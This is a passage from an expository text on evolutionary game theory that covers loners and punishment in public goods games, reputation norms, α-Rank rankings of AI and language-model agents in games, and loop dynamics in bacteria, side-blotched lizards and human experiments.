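The next table gives the time shares for this game and three variations on it. The last column is the average payoff calculated from those shares, given that each player earns 2 in a population of cooperators or punishers, 1 in a population of loners and 0 in a population of defectors.

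| Version | Cooperators | Punishers | Defectors | Loners | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0 |
| Optional, no punishers | 39% | – | 13% | 48% | 1.26 |
| Optional, with punishers | 14% | 72% | 5% | 9% | 1.81 |
| Optional, punishers also fine loners | 24% | 40% | 8% | 28% | 1.56 |

Without punishers, the population goes round the loner loop in one direction and spends the least time as defectors, because loners replace them most easily. The average payoff of 1.26 is above σ, which is not the case on the closed orbits of an infinite population.

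With punishers, the population still goes round the loop, but only about a third as often. About half of the takeovers from loners lead to punishers, and the population then stays there for a long time. No newcomer has a selective advantage against punishers, so only drift can remove them, and on average one in 100 cooperators who appear succeeds in replacing them. A plain cooperator population lasts until about 12 defectors have appeared. Loners account for only 9% of the time, but without them the population stays at defection. García and Traulsen made the same point about loners in 2012.

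The cooperators who replace punishers are second-order free riders, because they benefit from punishment without punishing anyone themselves. In a population without defectors, they get the same payoff as punishers and can spread by drift. Once they have taken over, nothing deters defectors, and the loop starts again. This invasion is indirect, like that of ALLC and then ALLD among TFT players. In simulations with a mutation rate of 0.001, punishers dominated most of the time, but they occasionally lost their dominance in this way, and a series of oscillations followed before they returned.

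Hauert and colleagues found that fining second-order free riders as well as defectors made little difference. A cooperator's failure to punish is visible only when there is a defector to punish. When mutations are rare, cooperators, punishers and defectors are seldom present at the same time, so second-order free riders are almost never fined.

Fining loners reduces the share of time the population spends cooperating, with or without punishment, from 86% to 64%. It gives an established population of punishers more protection, but a lone punisher among loners now has to pay to fine everyone else in the group, so its chance of taking over falls from 0.07 to 0.005.

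The advantage of voluntary participation also depends on selection strength. An earlier version of the study, *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (2007), gives a condition for punishers to do best in a compulsory game under weak selection. With c = 1 and a large population, it is

3(n − r) < n(n − 1)(f − g),

where f is the fine and g is its cost to the punisher. For the values above, the left side is 6 and the right side is 14, so under weak selection punishers are more common than defectors even without loners. Punishers do better than defectors when each makes up half the population, but under stronger selection they rarely get that far, because the first few lose too much by punishing.

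### Who may punish whom

With these four strategies, only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be punished. In experiments in several countries, however, people who contributed little sometimes punished those who contributed a lot, which is called antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, therefore let each player cooperate, defect or stay out, and separately choose whether to punish each of cooperators, defectors and loners. That gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies.

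They calculated the share of time the population spent using each strategy for 100,000 random sets of payoffs, with a population of 100, groups of five and rare mutations. On average, the population cooperated 34% of the time when nobody could punish and 87% of the time with the original four strategies. With all 24 strategies, the average was again 34%, and in more than 98% of the payoff sets the population cooperated less than half the time.

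Punishment stopped helping cooperators in particular because defectors and loners could use it too. Loners can invade a population of defectors unless the defectors punish them, and cooperators can invade a population of loners unless the loners punish them. The most common strategy of each kind punished whoever would otherwise have replaced it. The average time shares were 21% for cooperators who punished only defectors, 20% for defectors who punished only loners, and 22% for loners who punished only cooperators.

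A simplified calculation reproduces this result. It uses the takeover chances from the 2007 model and gives each of the three behaviours two versions, a plain one and one that punishes its usual successor. A newcomer of the punishing version has the same chance of taking over as a plain one, because it meets nobody it would punish. Once established, the punishing version can be replaced only by the plain version of the same behaviour, through drift, with probability 0.01. The population then spends about 35% of its time as cooperators, 30% as defectors and 36% as loners, close to Rand and Nowak's averages of 34%, 30% and 37% for all 24 strategies. If only cooperators have a punishing version, their share is 87%.

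The three shares are nearly equal because a punishing population lasts equally long whatever it does in the game. Drift removes the punishers only after about 100 suitable newcomers, so a punishing population lasts much longer than any plain one. The loop runs in the same direction as when nobody can punish, but the population completes it only about a sixth as often.

Strong fines therefore do not help cooperation when everyone can impose them. Rand and Nowak's payoff sets with more than 65% cooperation had a large r and an average fine of 0.11, compared with 7.45 over all sets. Weak fines cannot protect defectors and loners from being replaced. When the game was compulsory and the full range of punishment was available, cooperation never did better than defection, and defectors who punished cooperators were always the most common type.

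In 2025, García and Traulsen compared three sets of strategies for the same game:

| Strategies | Who can punish | Whom they can punish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cooperators | Defectors |
| 9 | Cooperators and defectors | Cooperators and defectors |
| 24 | Everyone | Everyone |

The set of nine strategies contains four kinds of cooperator, four kinds of defector and one loner. García and Traulsen used a population of 100 and groups of five, with r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1 and a selection strength of 1. A fine reduced the payoffs of both the punisher and the target by 1. They also varied the population size and the group size. Under strong selection, the sets of four and nine strategies gave the same level of cooperation, but cooperation collapsed with all 24 strategies.

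The set of nine includes antisocial punishment, since defectors can fine cooperators. This does not help defectors last longer, because loners usually replace them and nobody can fine loners. Loners cannot punish cooperators either. Loners can therefore still replace defectors, and cooperators can still replace loners, so only the cooperators' stage of the cycle can become longer. Antisocial punishment undermines the original result only when loners can punish and be punished.

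Whether a model should allow punishment between loners and participants depends on what the game represents. García and Traulsen give the example of a group hunt. People who stay at home cannot see who contributed, so it is reasonable to assume that they cannot punish the hunters. Whether the hunters could punish those who stayed at home depends on the situation. Rand and Nowak acknowledge that it may seem strange for loners to avoid the game but seek out cooperators to punish, though selection in their model strongly favours such loners.

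A longer list of strategies is not automatically a neutral one, as Jeong and colleagues show for an optional prisoner's dilemma between two players. They include m kinds of loner that behave identically, which has the same effect as making mutations to a single kind of loner m times as likely. In a large, well-mixed population under weak selection, cooperators are more common than defectors if

(1 + m/2)(R − P) > T − S.

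With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the condition requires at least three kinds of loner. As m grows, it approaches R > P, which every prisoner's dilemma satisfies. Listing the same behaviour several times can therefore determine whether cooperators or defectors are more common. A modeller who includes every possible strategy still has to decide which differences make two strategies distinct and how often mutation produces each strategy.

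### Reputations and drifting norms

People can also protect themselves by helping only those with a good reputation. In models of this behavior, called indirect reciprocity, a player decides whether to give up some payoff to help another, and observers then judge the decision. If reputations are either good or bad, there are four action rules: help everyone, help nobody, help only people with a good reputation, or help only people with a bad one.

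A social norm determines who gets a good or bad reputation. Under the norm called stern judging, people get a good reputation if they help good people or refuse to help bad ones, and a bad reputation otherwise. Most models fix the norm for the whole population and let only the action rules evolve. García and Traulsen describe such a model with stern judging and the four action rules. In it, a population of 50 reaches a high level of cooperation.

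They compare it with a version by Xu, Garcia and Handfield in which each player's norm evolves too. A norm specifies whether to judge a player as good or bad in each of four cases, helping or refusing to help someone who is good or bad, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible norms. Combining these with the four action rules gives 64 strategies. In this version, cooperation collapses. García and Traulsen add that simulations with more complex norms have confirmed the lack of cooperation.

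They attribute the collapse to drift between players who have the same action rule but different norms. These players earn the same payoffs, so selection does not preserve a norm that supports cooperation. For example, if two norms differ only in how to judge someone who helps a bad person, players using either norm make the same judgments as long as nobody has a bad reputation. The difference starts to affect payoffs only when defectors appear, and by then the population may have lost the norm that would have kept them out.

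García and Traulsen write that the norms cycle, but this cycling differs from the loner loop. In the loner loop, selection favours each takeover, and the population goes round in one direction. Each newcomer has a 0.07 to 0.25 chance of taking over, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer. Neutral norms replace one another only by drift, which produces no net flow if mutation is equally likely in every direction.

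Selection matters in the reputation model only when the population reaches a norm under which defectors can spread. Like the step from punishers to cooperators in the public goods game, the drift to such a norm has no preferred direction, but it exposes the population to a step that selection drives one way. García and Traulsen report levels of cooperation for the two versions, but not the net flows that would show whether the sequence of cooperation, drift and collapse has a preferred direction.

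## Measured contests between AI agents

In every model so far, the modeller chose the payoffs. With AI agents, researchers can measure them by having the agents play one another many times and averaging the results. In *α-Rank* (2019), Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues built a network of fixation probabilities from such measurements and ranked the agents by the share of time the population spends with each one.

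### From match results to a ranking

The method treats each agent as a strategy and starts from a table of each agent's average payoff against every other agent, such as its win rate. It then assumes a population of m individuals who each use one of the agents and copy one another by the standard imitation formula, with rare mutations. Here α denotes the selection strength, written β elsewhere.

In the single-population version of α-Rank, an agent's payoff is only what it earns against its rival, whereas the earlier models average over everyone an individual meets, including users of its own strategy. The newcomer's advantage, D, is what it earns from the resident minus what the resident earns from it. D stays the same throughout a takeover, so the earlier formula for a constant advantage applies, with α in place of β and m in place of N. The agent with the higher payoff then always has a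 greater than 1/m chance of taking over, and its rival always has a smaller than 1/m chance. The chance rule and the reverse rule therefore always agree, and no pair can be bistable or coexist.

The network diagrams show only the arrows whose fixation probability is at least 1/m. The agent with the largest time share ranks first. The ranking can depend on α, so Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing α and recalculating until the ranking stops changing.

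Ignoring what agents earn against copies of themselves does no harm in a game like chess, where any agent scores 50% against its copy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it removes the cycle of ALLD, TFT and ALLC, because ALLD outscores TFT head-to-head and so the arrow between them points to ALLD.

In games with different roles, such as the seats at a poker table, each point in the network is a combination of agents, one from each role's population.

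Very strong selection simplifies the network. Suppose a population has 50 members and one agent beats another in 55% of games, so D = 0.1. At α = 1, the better agent takes over with probability 0.096 and the worse one with probability 0.0007. At α = 100, the better agent is practically certain to take over. In the limit of infinite α, only the direction of each arrow matters, and the population ends up in a group of agents that no arrow leaves. Every other agent has a time share of zero. Without ties, there is only one such group, either a single agent or a set connected by loops.

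### What a single rating misses

Elo, a rating system from chess, gives each player one number and predicts each match from the difference between the two players' numbers. If these ratings determined the results, there could be no cycles, just as there are none in a potential game. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, so the system wrongly predicts an even chance in each of the three matches between them.

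Their time shares are also equal, at one third each for every α. Readers therefore cannot tell rock-paper-scissors from three evenly matched agents by the scores alone, but they can by the arrows.

The time shares are more informative when the loop is uneven. Omidshafiei and colleagues use a biased game whose Nash equilibrium is 1/16 rock, 5/8 paper and 5/16 scissors. These proportions fit a game in which rock beats scissors by 1, paper beats rock by 0.5 and scissors beat paper by 0.1, with the loser losing what the winner gains. With m = 50, the time shares are:

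| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| 1 | 19% | 67% | 14% |
| 10 | 32% | 37% | 32% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At moderate α, the population plays paper most of the time, because scissors beats it only narrowly. When α is very large, a mutant that wins narrowly is as likely to take over as one that wins by a wide margin, so the first mutant that beats the current strategy replaces it.

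Ratings also depend on which other agents take part. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that copies of a weak agent can inflate another agent's Elo rating. Suppose a fourth agent loses 55% of its games against each of rock, paper and scissors but beats a crowd of weak agents far more reliably than those three do. It can get the highest rating, even though its time share under very strong selection is zero.

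Duplicate agents can also distort the share of time a population spends at each strategy. If the pool contains two identical scissors agents, rock's share under very strong selection rises to 40% and paper's falls to 20%, because twice as many possible mutants can now replace paper.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle still use single ratings for language models on ten games in their Game Arena. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one strength and sets its chance of winning to its share of the two players' combined strength. Their scheduler requests fewer matches between two models once their fitted strengths are clearly different, which cut the number of matches by 61.7%. If three models beat one another in a balanced loop, their fitted strengths would be equal, so the scheduler would treat every pair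 as undecided, however one-sided the results.

### Loops among trained agents

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied their method to several sets of agents, mostly using results that others had already published. The first set was seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo, each with a different combination of three components. The version with all three had a time share of 1, and there were no loops.

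The second set was 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero from different points in its training. The final snapshot had the largest time share, 0.39, followed by three other late snapshots with 0.22, 0.19 and 0.14. A snapshot from 86% of the way through training came fifth, with 0.05, ahead of several later ones. Under very strong selection, agents can share the time only if they tie or lie on loops. The split suggests loops among the late snapshots, unless some results were too close for the α used to separate the agents.

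Loops were most common in simulated soccer, where ten agents, each trained with a different method, played two against two. Six agents had positive time shares, of 0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04, and the other four had none. The three with the largest shares were those named strongest in the soccer study, and the other three had positive shares because of the loops.

In a simplified form of poker with three players and four strategies for each seat, the highest-ranked of the 64 combinations had a time share of 0.22. With four players there were 256 combinations, and the highest share was 0.08.

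No population of AI agents went through these takeovers. A time share of 0.39 describes what would happen if people used only these agents, copied successful ones and occasionally switched at random. In practice, developers retrain and replace agents and introduce new ones that were not in the table. García and Traulsen add that the details of commercial agents are unlikely to become fully transparent, which makes it hard to list the strategies a population might meet.

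*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) applies α-Rank to five language models playing a persuasion game set in recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. One model, the sender, makes claims about private information, and the other, the receiver, decides which claims to pay to check. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers, and the results were not transitive. The paper uses α = 50, at which a payoff advantage of 0.1 gives the better agent a 99% chance of taking over, so its rankings are close to the strong-selection limit.

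In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025), two language-model agents together account for almost all the time at high α. In a single population, this suggests a tie or near-tie between them rather than a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three agents.

### How many games an arrow needs

Measured payoffs contain chance errors, and under very strong selection a small error can reverse an arrow. In the biased game above, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so that scissors win 55% of their games against paper. In a test of 100 games, paper would still come out ahead about 13% of the time. This would reverse the arrow from paper to scissors, so paper would appear to beat both rivals, and its time share at infinite α would be 100% instead of 33%. The two would finish level about 5% of the time, and paper's share would then be 96%, because scissors could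 replace it only by drift.

Weaker selection reduces the effect of such errors. At α = 0.1, paper's share would rise from 68% to 86% if the measured margin of 0.1 favoured paper instead of scissors.

In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) calculated how many games are needed to compare strategies. At infinite α, the number grows with the inverse square of the payoff gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of games needed. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no fixed number of games can settle the comparison.

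They also developed a procedure that keeps sampling until the uncertainty ranges of the two payoffs being compared no longer overlap. They tested it on the soccer results with a separate population for each side, so ten agents gave 900 comparisons. The strictest versions used all 100,000 games allowed. At finite α, reasonably accurate time shares for soccer and poker required on the order of 1,000 games per combination of agents, and more as α increased.

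Rowland and colleagues also work out how uncertainty about payoffs affects the ranking, by finding the largest and smallest time share that an agent could have in any network the data allow. Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain*, need fewer games because they choose the matches that they expect to reveal most about the time shares. Another successor, *α^α-Rank* (2019), uses approximate optimisation to handle many more agents.

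Small samples are a particular problem in games with many players. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies α-Rank to 16 game-playing algorithms because tables of pairwise win rates miss cycles. The evaluation used about 17,100 games per environment. Ignoring seat order, 16 algorithms can fill four seats in 3,876 ways, so an even split would give each combination four or five games.

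### Simulated evolution of language-model strategies

α-Rank calculates a population's long-run behaviour from a payoff table, but researchers can also simulate the population directly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, did this with strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that four language models wrote. The approach comes from a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt and converted them into computer programs. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds to measure the payoffs.

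The simulated population had 12 members, each aggressive, cooperative or neutral. In each match, a member used a randomly chosen strategy of its type. Every simulation ran without new mutants until one type had taken over, so it could show which type won but not whether the population would cycle.

If only chance mattered, each type would take over in one third of runs starting from equal numbers. Without mistakes, aggressive players took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Cooperative players were the most frequent winners in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of coming out wrong, aggressive players took over more often in all twelve combinations, in 14% to 40% of runs.

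The measured payoffs explain why these strategies do not repeat the loop of ALLD, TFT and ALLC. In nine of the twelve combinations without mistakes, cooperative players earned more than aggressive ones in any mixture of the two. In the other three, they earned more once their share of a large population passed a threshold, which ranged from 2% to 28%. The reverse rule therefore gives an arrow from aggressive to cooperative in all twelve. Unlike ALLC, these cooperative strategies retaliate. Those that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote in response to the direct prompt, for example, cooperated in fewer than 3% of their moves against aggressive players. A loop of the three types would have to lead from cooperative to neutral and then to aggressive, but aggressive takeovers were rare, so there is little sign of the last step.

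The results may depend on the simulation's design. Zúñiga Bolívar points to a later study of hundreds of agents by Willis and colleagues, in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. The 2026 simulations also varied the starting mixture and the rate of mistakes, but not the selection strength.

Few other studies of language models come close to the rare-mutation setting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the replicator equation to three types of programs that language models wrote. In a coin-collecting game, one type wins from most starting mixtures. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments between language models and classic strategies. In the run with mutation, the population stayed diverse, so a network of takeovers would describe it poorly. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) calculates fixation probabilities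 in the rare-mutation limit and includes language-model agents, but its payoffs are assumed rather than measured.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how selection strength affects the time shares of ALLC, ALLD, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift in a population of 100. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect in this model as multiplying the selection strength, β, by ten. The four strategies had similar shares when payoffs were small, but ALLD had nearly all of the time when payoffs were large. ALLD's share was higher at the largest payoff scale than at the smallest in all 80 parameter settings tested.

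They then had five language models play 10,000 ten-round games with the same range of payoff scales. Overall, the language models cooperated more as the payoffs grew, the opposite of what the evolutionary model would suggest. This does not test the evolutionary model, because the language models never copied one another. But it does raise a problem for measured payoffs, because Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% to 91% of its moves, depending on the scale of the numbers in the prompt. Rescaling a finished payoff table leaves every arrow's direction unchanged, but a new table measured at a different scale could have different arrows.

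## Experiments and field observations: bacteria, lizards and people

Researchers measured the payoffs for the AI agents in the previous section and calculated how one strategy would take over from another. With bacteria, lizards and people, they can watch the make-up of a real population change, though they rarely know the full payoff table.

Biologists and economists use "rock-paper-scissors" to describe proportions that oscillate, types that take over a population one after another, and any three types that displace one another in separate pairwise contests. A study can show one of these patterns without the others. A loop of fixation probabilities predicts the succession of takeovers.

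### Toxin-producing bacteria on plates and in flasks

Some strains of the gut bacterium E. coli carry genes for a colicin, a toxin that kills other E. coli, and for a protein that makes the carrier immune. Sensitive cells occasionally become resistant through mutations in the membrane proteins that let the toxin in. Those proteins also take up nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. Carrying the toxin genes can slow growth even more. In that case producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers.

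In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale published an experiment with colicin-producing, sensitive and resistant strains of bacteria. In liquid culture, resistant cells doubled 0.59 times as often as sensitive cells and 1.91 times as often as producers. On plates, the figures were 0.73 and 1.90. The biologists gave no such figure for producers against sensitive cells, but drops of colicin cleared large patches in a layer of sensitive cells.

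They then grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 bacterial generations, with three replicates in each of three environments:

| Environment | Daily transfer to fresh food | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shaken flask | 1 part in 675 of the mixed liquid | Only resistant cells remained detectable |
| Static plate | A velvet stamp that preserved the spatial pattern | All three strains stayed at high densities |
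| Mixed plate | The same stamp, pressed several times at different angles | Only resistant cells remained detectable |

Photographs of the static plates show patches of resistant cells advancing into producers, and producers advancing into sensitive cells. Sensitive and resistant patches look too similar for the photographs to show sensitive cells advancing into resistant ones, but the sensitive strain did not steadily decline, which suggests that it was gaining ground somewhere.

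The static plates therefore show many small takeovers but no overall one. The flasks come closer to showing one takeover after another. In the biologists' simulation of a well-mixed population, producers drive the sensitive cells extinct, and resistant cells then outcompete the producers. The sequence stops there because no sensitive cells are left to replace the resistant ones. The flasks reached the same outcome.

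The simulation also shows why a single producer would struggle to take over a flask. When the program updates a site, a producer there dies with probability 1/3, and a sensitive cell dies with probability 1/4 plus 3/4 times the fraction of surrounding sites that hold producers. In a well-mixed population, producers therefore do better than sensitive cells only if they fill more than a ninth of all sites, or a sixth of the living cells. The two are bistable, with the same balance point as TFT and ALLD in the ten-round example with a cost of 2. In a large population under such strong selection, a lone producer would almost never take over, so the chance rule gives no arrow from sensitive cells to producers, although the reverse rule does.

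A lone producer is better off on a static plate because its toxin stays close by. In the simulation, each cell has eight surrounding sites, so one producer fills an eighth of the sites around its neighbour, just above the threshold of a ninth.

The biologists stopped the experiment after a week because the sensitive strain was producing many new resistant mutants. Mutants were appearing about as fast as the contests between strains ended, so the population was not in the rare-mutation limit.

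Spatial structure does not always preserve all three strains. *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions* describes an experiment that began with a single droplet containing equal numbers of each strain, instead of a regular pattern of separate colonies. The pairs still had a rock-paper-scissors relationship, but the strains did not cycle. As the colony spread, the sensitive strain died out, and resistant cells and producers divided the growing edge into separate sectors. Blackman's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*, a news report, covers work by Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley, who suggest that E. coli strains in the intestines of mice have a rock-paper-scissors dynamic, but others remained unconvinced.

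### Engineered strains and the weakest toxin

The 2002 experiment lasted only a week and did not compare the strength of all three links. Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020), in *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains*, built a loop that they could run for longer and use to compare the strength of all three links. They gave each of three E. coli strains a different toxin, immunity to that toxin, and immunity to the toxin of the strain it was meant to kill. The three strains grew at similar rates, so the toxins determined which strain won.

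| Contest | Time for the winner to eliminate the loser |
|---|---|
| Red kills Green | Under 5 days |
| Green kills Blue | 6 days |
| Blue kills Red | 7 days |

These are complete pairwise takeovers, which the 2002 study did not time. However, each contest started with the two strains arranged in a grid of small colonies, so these are not takeovers by a single newcomer.

When all three strains shared a plate, Blue, which had the weakest toxin, usually took over. Liao and colleagues mixed the strains at five starting densities and moved them to fresh plates every day. Blue took over at four. At the fifth, all three strains survived all 30 days, including a small patch of Green that had escaped Red's first attack and could spread into Blue. A robot then laid out the strains in regular grids at three densities, and Blue took over again.

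Red quickly eliminated Green, the only strain that could kill Blue, and Blue then slowly defeated Red. Blue might have won because it was the enemy of the strongest strain, or because its own toxin was the weakest. To separate the two explanations, Liao and colleagues reversed the loop by swapping the second immunity genes, so that Blue killed Green, Green killed Red and Red killed Blue. Green was now the enemy of the strongest strain, but Blue still won. This supports the second explanation and agrees with the calculations of Berr and colleagues for large populations that contain all three types.

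The evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests, because the researchers ran each arrangement only once per density. Their simulations, with 100 runs for each combination of toxin strengths, also gave other results. When the intermediate toxin was nearly as weak as the weakest, the intermediate strain was the most likely winner, and some combinations allowed lasting coexistence. The strongest strain won only when it started in the centre of concentric rings, where the strain it could kill separated it from the strain that could kill it.

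If newcomers were rare, the strain that took longest to be replaced would hold the population for the largest share of the time. If a stronger toxin also gave a lone newcomer a better chance of taking over, Red, the strain with the strongest toxin, would be the hardest to replace, because Blue, the strain that replaces it, has a weak toxin. In the reversed loop, Green would be the hardest to replace. The plates did not test this, because no new strain arrived after the first day and the experiment ended when one strain was left.

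### How rare loops are in surveys

In both E. coli studies, the researchers built the loop themselves, by selecting resistant mutants or adding genes. Researchers also use surveys to look for loops among bacteria that nobody chose for that purpose.

In *Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy*, Higgins, Friedman and colleagues (2017) studied the contests among 20 strains that live together in soil. If a coin flip decided each contest, about 285 of the 1,140 possible triples would be rock-paper-scissors loops. With random payoffs in a large population, the number would be about 150. Higgins and colleagues found a strong hierarchy with no significant loops in several environments. When they grew all 20 strains together, only three of the most competitive survived.

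Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, took apart 12 stable communities of three to ten species and ran hundreds of contests between pairs of their members. One species usually eliminated the other, and the outcomes formed a strong hierarchy. The most abundant species tended to win. In *Microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts*, an article from CNB-CSIC, a Spanish research centre that took part, Álvaro Sánchez, who led the study, says the experiments rule out a rock-paper-scissors mechanism.

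The same pattern appears in rhizobia, bacteria that live in the roots of plants. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* reports pairwise tests in which strains competed to colonise a host. There were no rock-paper-scissors loops, although the outcome of some contests differed between replicates. The dominance order also held in a community of eight strains.

Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026), in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, put the frequency of loops in such laboratory communities at 0 to 0.3% of triples, compared with about 25% expected if a coin flip decided the winner of each pair. With random payoffs, loops made up only 7.7% of the triples in which one strategy dominated the other in every pair, which is still at least 25 times their frequency in these communities. Some other natural communities do appear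 to have many loops.

A likely reason is that one trait decides most contests. Many laboratory communities live on a single food source, and the species that uses it most efficiently tends to beat the others. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi modelled such competition, together with species feeding on one another's waste, and found far fewer loops than in random communities. They found the same when species differed in how large a population they could sustain alone, because the species that reach high numbers harm others the most and suffer the least. In both cases, the species can be roughly ranked by competitive strength, and no loop can form if each species beats only those ranked below it.

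A loop based on toxins also requires that resistance slow growth, but by less than making the toxin does. If resistance did not slow growth, sensitive cells would have no advantage over resistant ones, and if it slowed growth more than making the toxin does, resistant cells could not replace producers. Even with growth rates in the right order, strains died out in the simulations published with the 2002 experiment when the reductions in growth were too large or too small.

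The surveys may still miss some of the loops that fixation probabilities can produce, because most of these loops include at least one bistable or coexisting pair, and a count of one-way exclusions leaves such pairs out. In a bistable pair, the species that starts out more common wins. Among Streptomyces, soil bacteria that make many antibiotics, these pairs are almost as frequent as pairs in which one species wins from any start, so no ranking can cover every pair. The direction of a fixation arrow for a bistable pair depends on the balance point, which a contest from a single starting mixture does not reveal.

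Experiments can also find departures from a simple ranking without finding loops. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* tests whether the fitness difference between two strains can be predicted from each one's difference from a third. The observed value typically differed from the prediction by around 20%, in either direction. This discrepancy corresponds to a nonzero gap sum, which is necessary but not sufficient for a loop.

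Pairwise results also don't reliably predict which species will live together. In some stable communities, 60% to 70% of pairs cannot coexist on their own. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi reproduce this in a model without any rock-paper-scissors loops. In their model, a species can harm a rival directly but help it more by suppressing the rival's other competitors. These indirect effects can become so strong that small measurement errors ruin a prediction. In one set of simulations with a 10% error in the measured interactions, only about half of the communities predicted to coexist would really have done so, and in a more sensitive set only 15% would have.

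### Three kinds of male lizard

The best-known field example is the side-blotched lizard of the western United States. Males with orange throats are aggressive and hold large territories with many females. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow-throated males look like females, hold no territory and sneak onto other males' territories. Orange males take females from blue ones, yellow males sneak past orange ones, and blue males guard against yellow ones.

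Sinervo and Lively followed a population on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995, with between 62 and 127 males a year in the last five years. Hilbe (2025), in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*, uses their 1996 paper as an opening example. They measured a male's success by the number of females living only within his range, plus his share of females whose ranges overlapped with those of several males. They then estimated how much each neighbour of a given colour added or took away. Multiplying by the average number of such neighbours gives a rough idea of the total effect:

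| Male and neighbour | Effect of each neighbour, in females | Average number of such neighbours | Average effect per male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue next to orange, 1992 | −0.11 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Orange next to blue, 1993 | +1.10 | 0.09 | +0.10 |
| Yellow next to orange, 1992 | +0.77 | 0.46 | +0.35 |
| Orange next to yellow, 1995 | −0.55 | 2.25 | −1.24 |
| Blue next to yellow | +0.25 | 0.63 | +0.16 |

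All five effects have the sign that a rock-paper-scissors game requires. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. This cycle took four years, although the study is often summarised as a six-year oscillation because the fieldwork lasted six years. A single cycle is weak evidence of a direction, because a population that wandered at random from blue through both other colours and back would follow the predicted order half the time.

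Later data are more persuasive. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) uses counts of the original population up to 2013 and of three others that researchers had founded in 1999 with laboratory-bred lizards. A different colour was most common in each founding group. Friedman and colleagues looked for the payoff matrix that best explained the yearly changes in colour proportions. Orange was the best reply to blue, yellow to orange and blue to yellow, and the estimated model produced oscillations of four to five years, as in the field. The four populations synchronised within ten generations, which Friedman and colleagues attribute to shared weather.

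The estimated payoffs imply that the colours coexist rather than take over in succession. When most males had the same colour, they did worse than males of either other colour, so selection would preserve a mixture of any two colours. With all three present, the model pulls strongly towards a stable mixture. The colour frequencies oscillate around that mixture, and chance and weather keep pushing them away from it. Chance matters because the estimates imply random variation like that of a breeding population of only about 20 to 35 males.

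Genetic evidence casts doubt on whether the three colours are three heritable strategies. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) compared the genomes of males of the three colours and found a difference in one region, next to a gene involved in making pigments and several hormones and neurotransmitters. All 44 orange males had two copies of one variant, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other. Yellow males had no variant of their own, and most of them, about 91% by the researchers' estimate, also had at least one copy of the variant found in blue males.

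Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant turns yellow if he fails to win a territory. Some yellow males turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory becomes free. Fourteen years of field surveys support the proposal. Years with many blue males also had many yellow ones, and both were rarer when orange was common. If each colour had its own variant, the proportions of blue and yellow would tend to move weakly in opposite directions.

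If they are right, only two heritable types remain, and the only homogeneous populations are one of orange males and one that contains both blue and yellow males. Fixation arrows between two populations cannot form a loop. The proportions can still oscillate, because they change in yearly steps and can overshoot the balance point. One version of Corl and colleagues' two-variant model has cycles of six generations, much closer to the roughly five years seen in the field than the 44 generations of their three-variant model. Friedman and colleagues' payoff estimates assume three variants, so the exact values need recalculating.

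The new model also explains how small populations keep all three colours. In simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations, the three-variant version lost at least one variant in 91% of runs. The two-variant version, in which 40% of males carrying the blue variant turn yellow, lost one in only 3%. In nature, the species has lost its mixture of colours eight times in different places. These losses are fixations, but nothing suggests that a new colour then invaded and started the next stage of a cycle.

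### Choosing to stay out of a public goods game

Human experiments have come closest to testing the individual steps of the loner loop, in which defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors and cooperators replace loners. In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) let people contribute to a common pool, share in it without contributing, or stay out for a safe payoff. They tested each step by showing participants false figures for how many people had made each choice.

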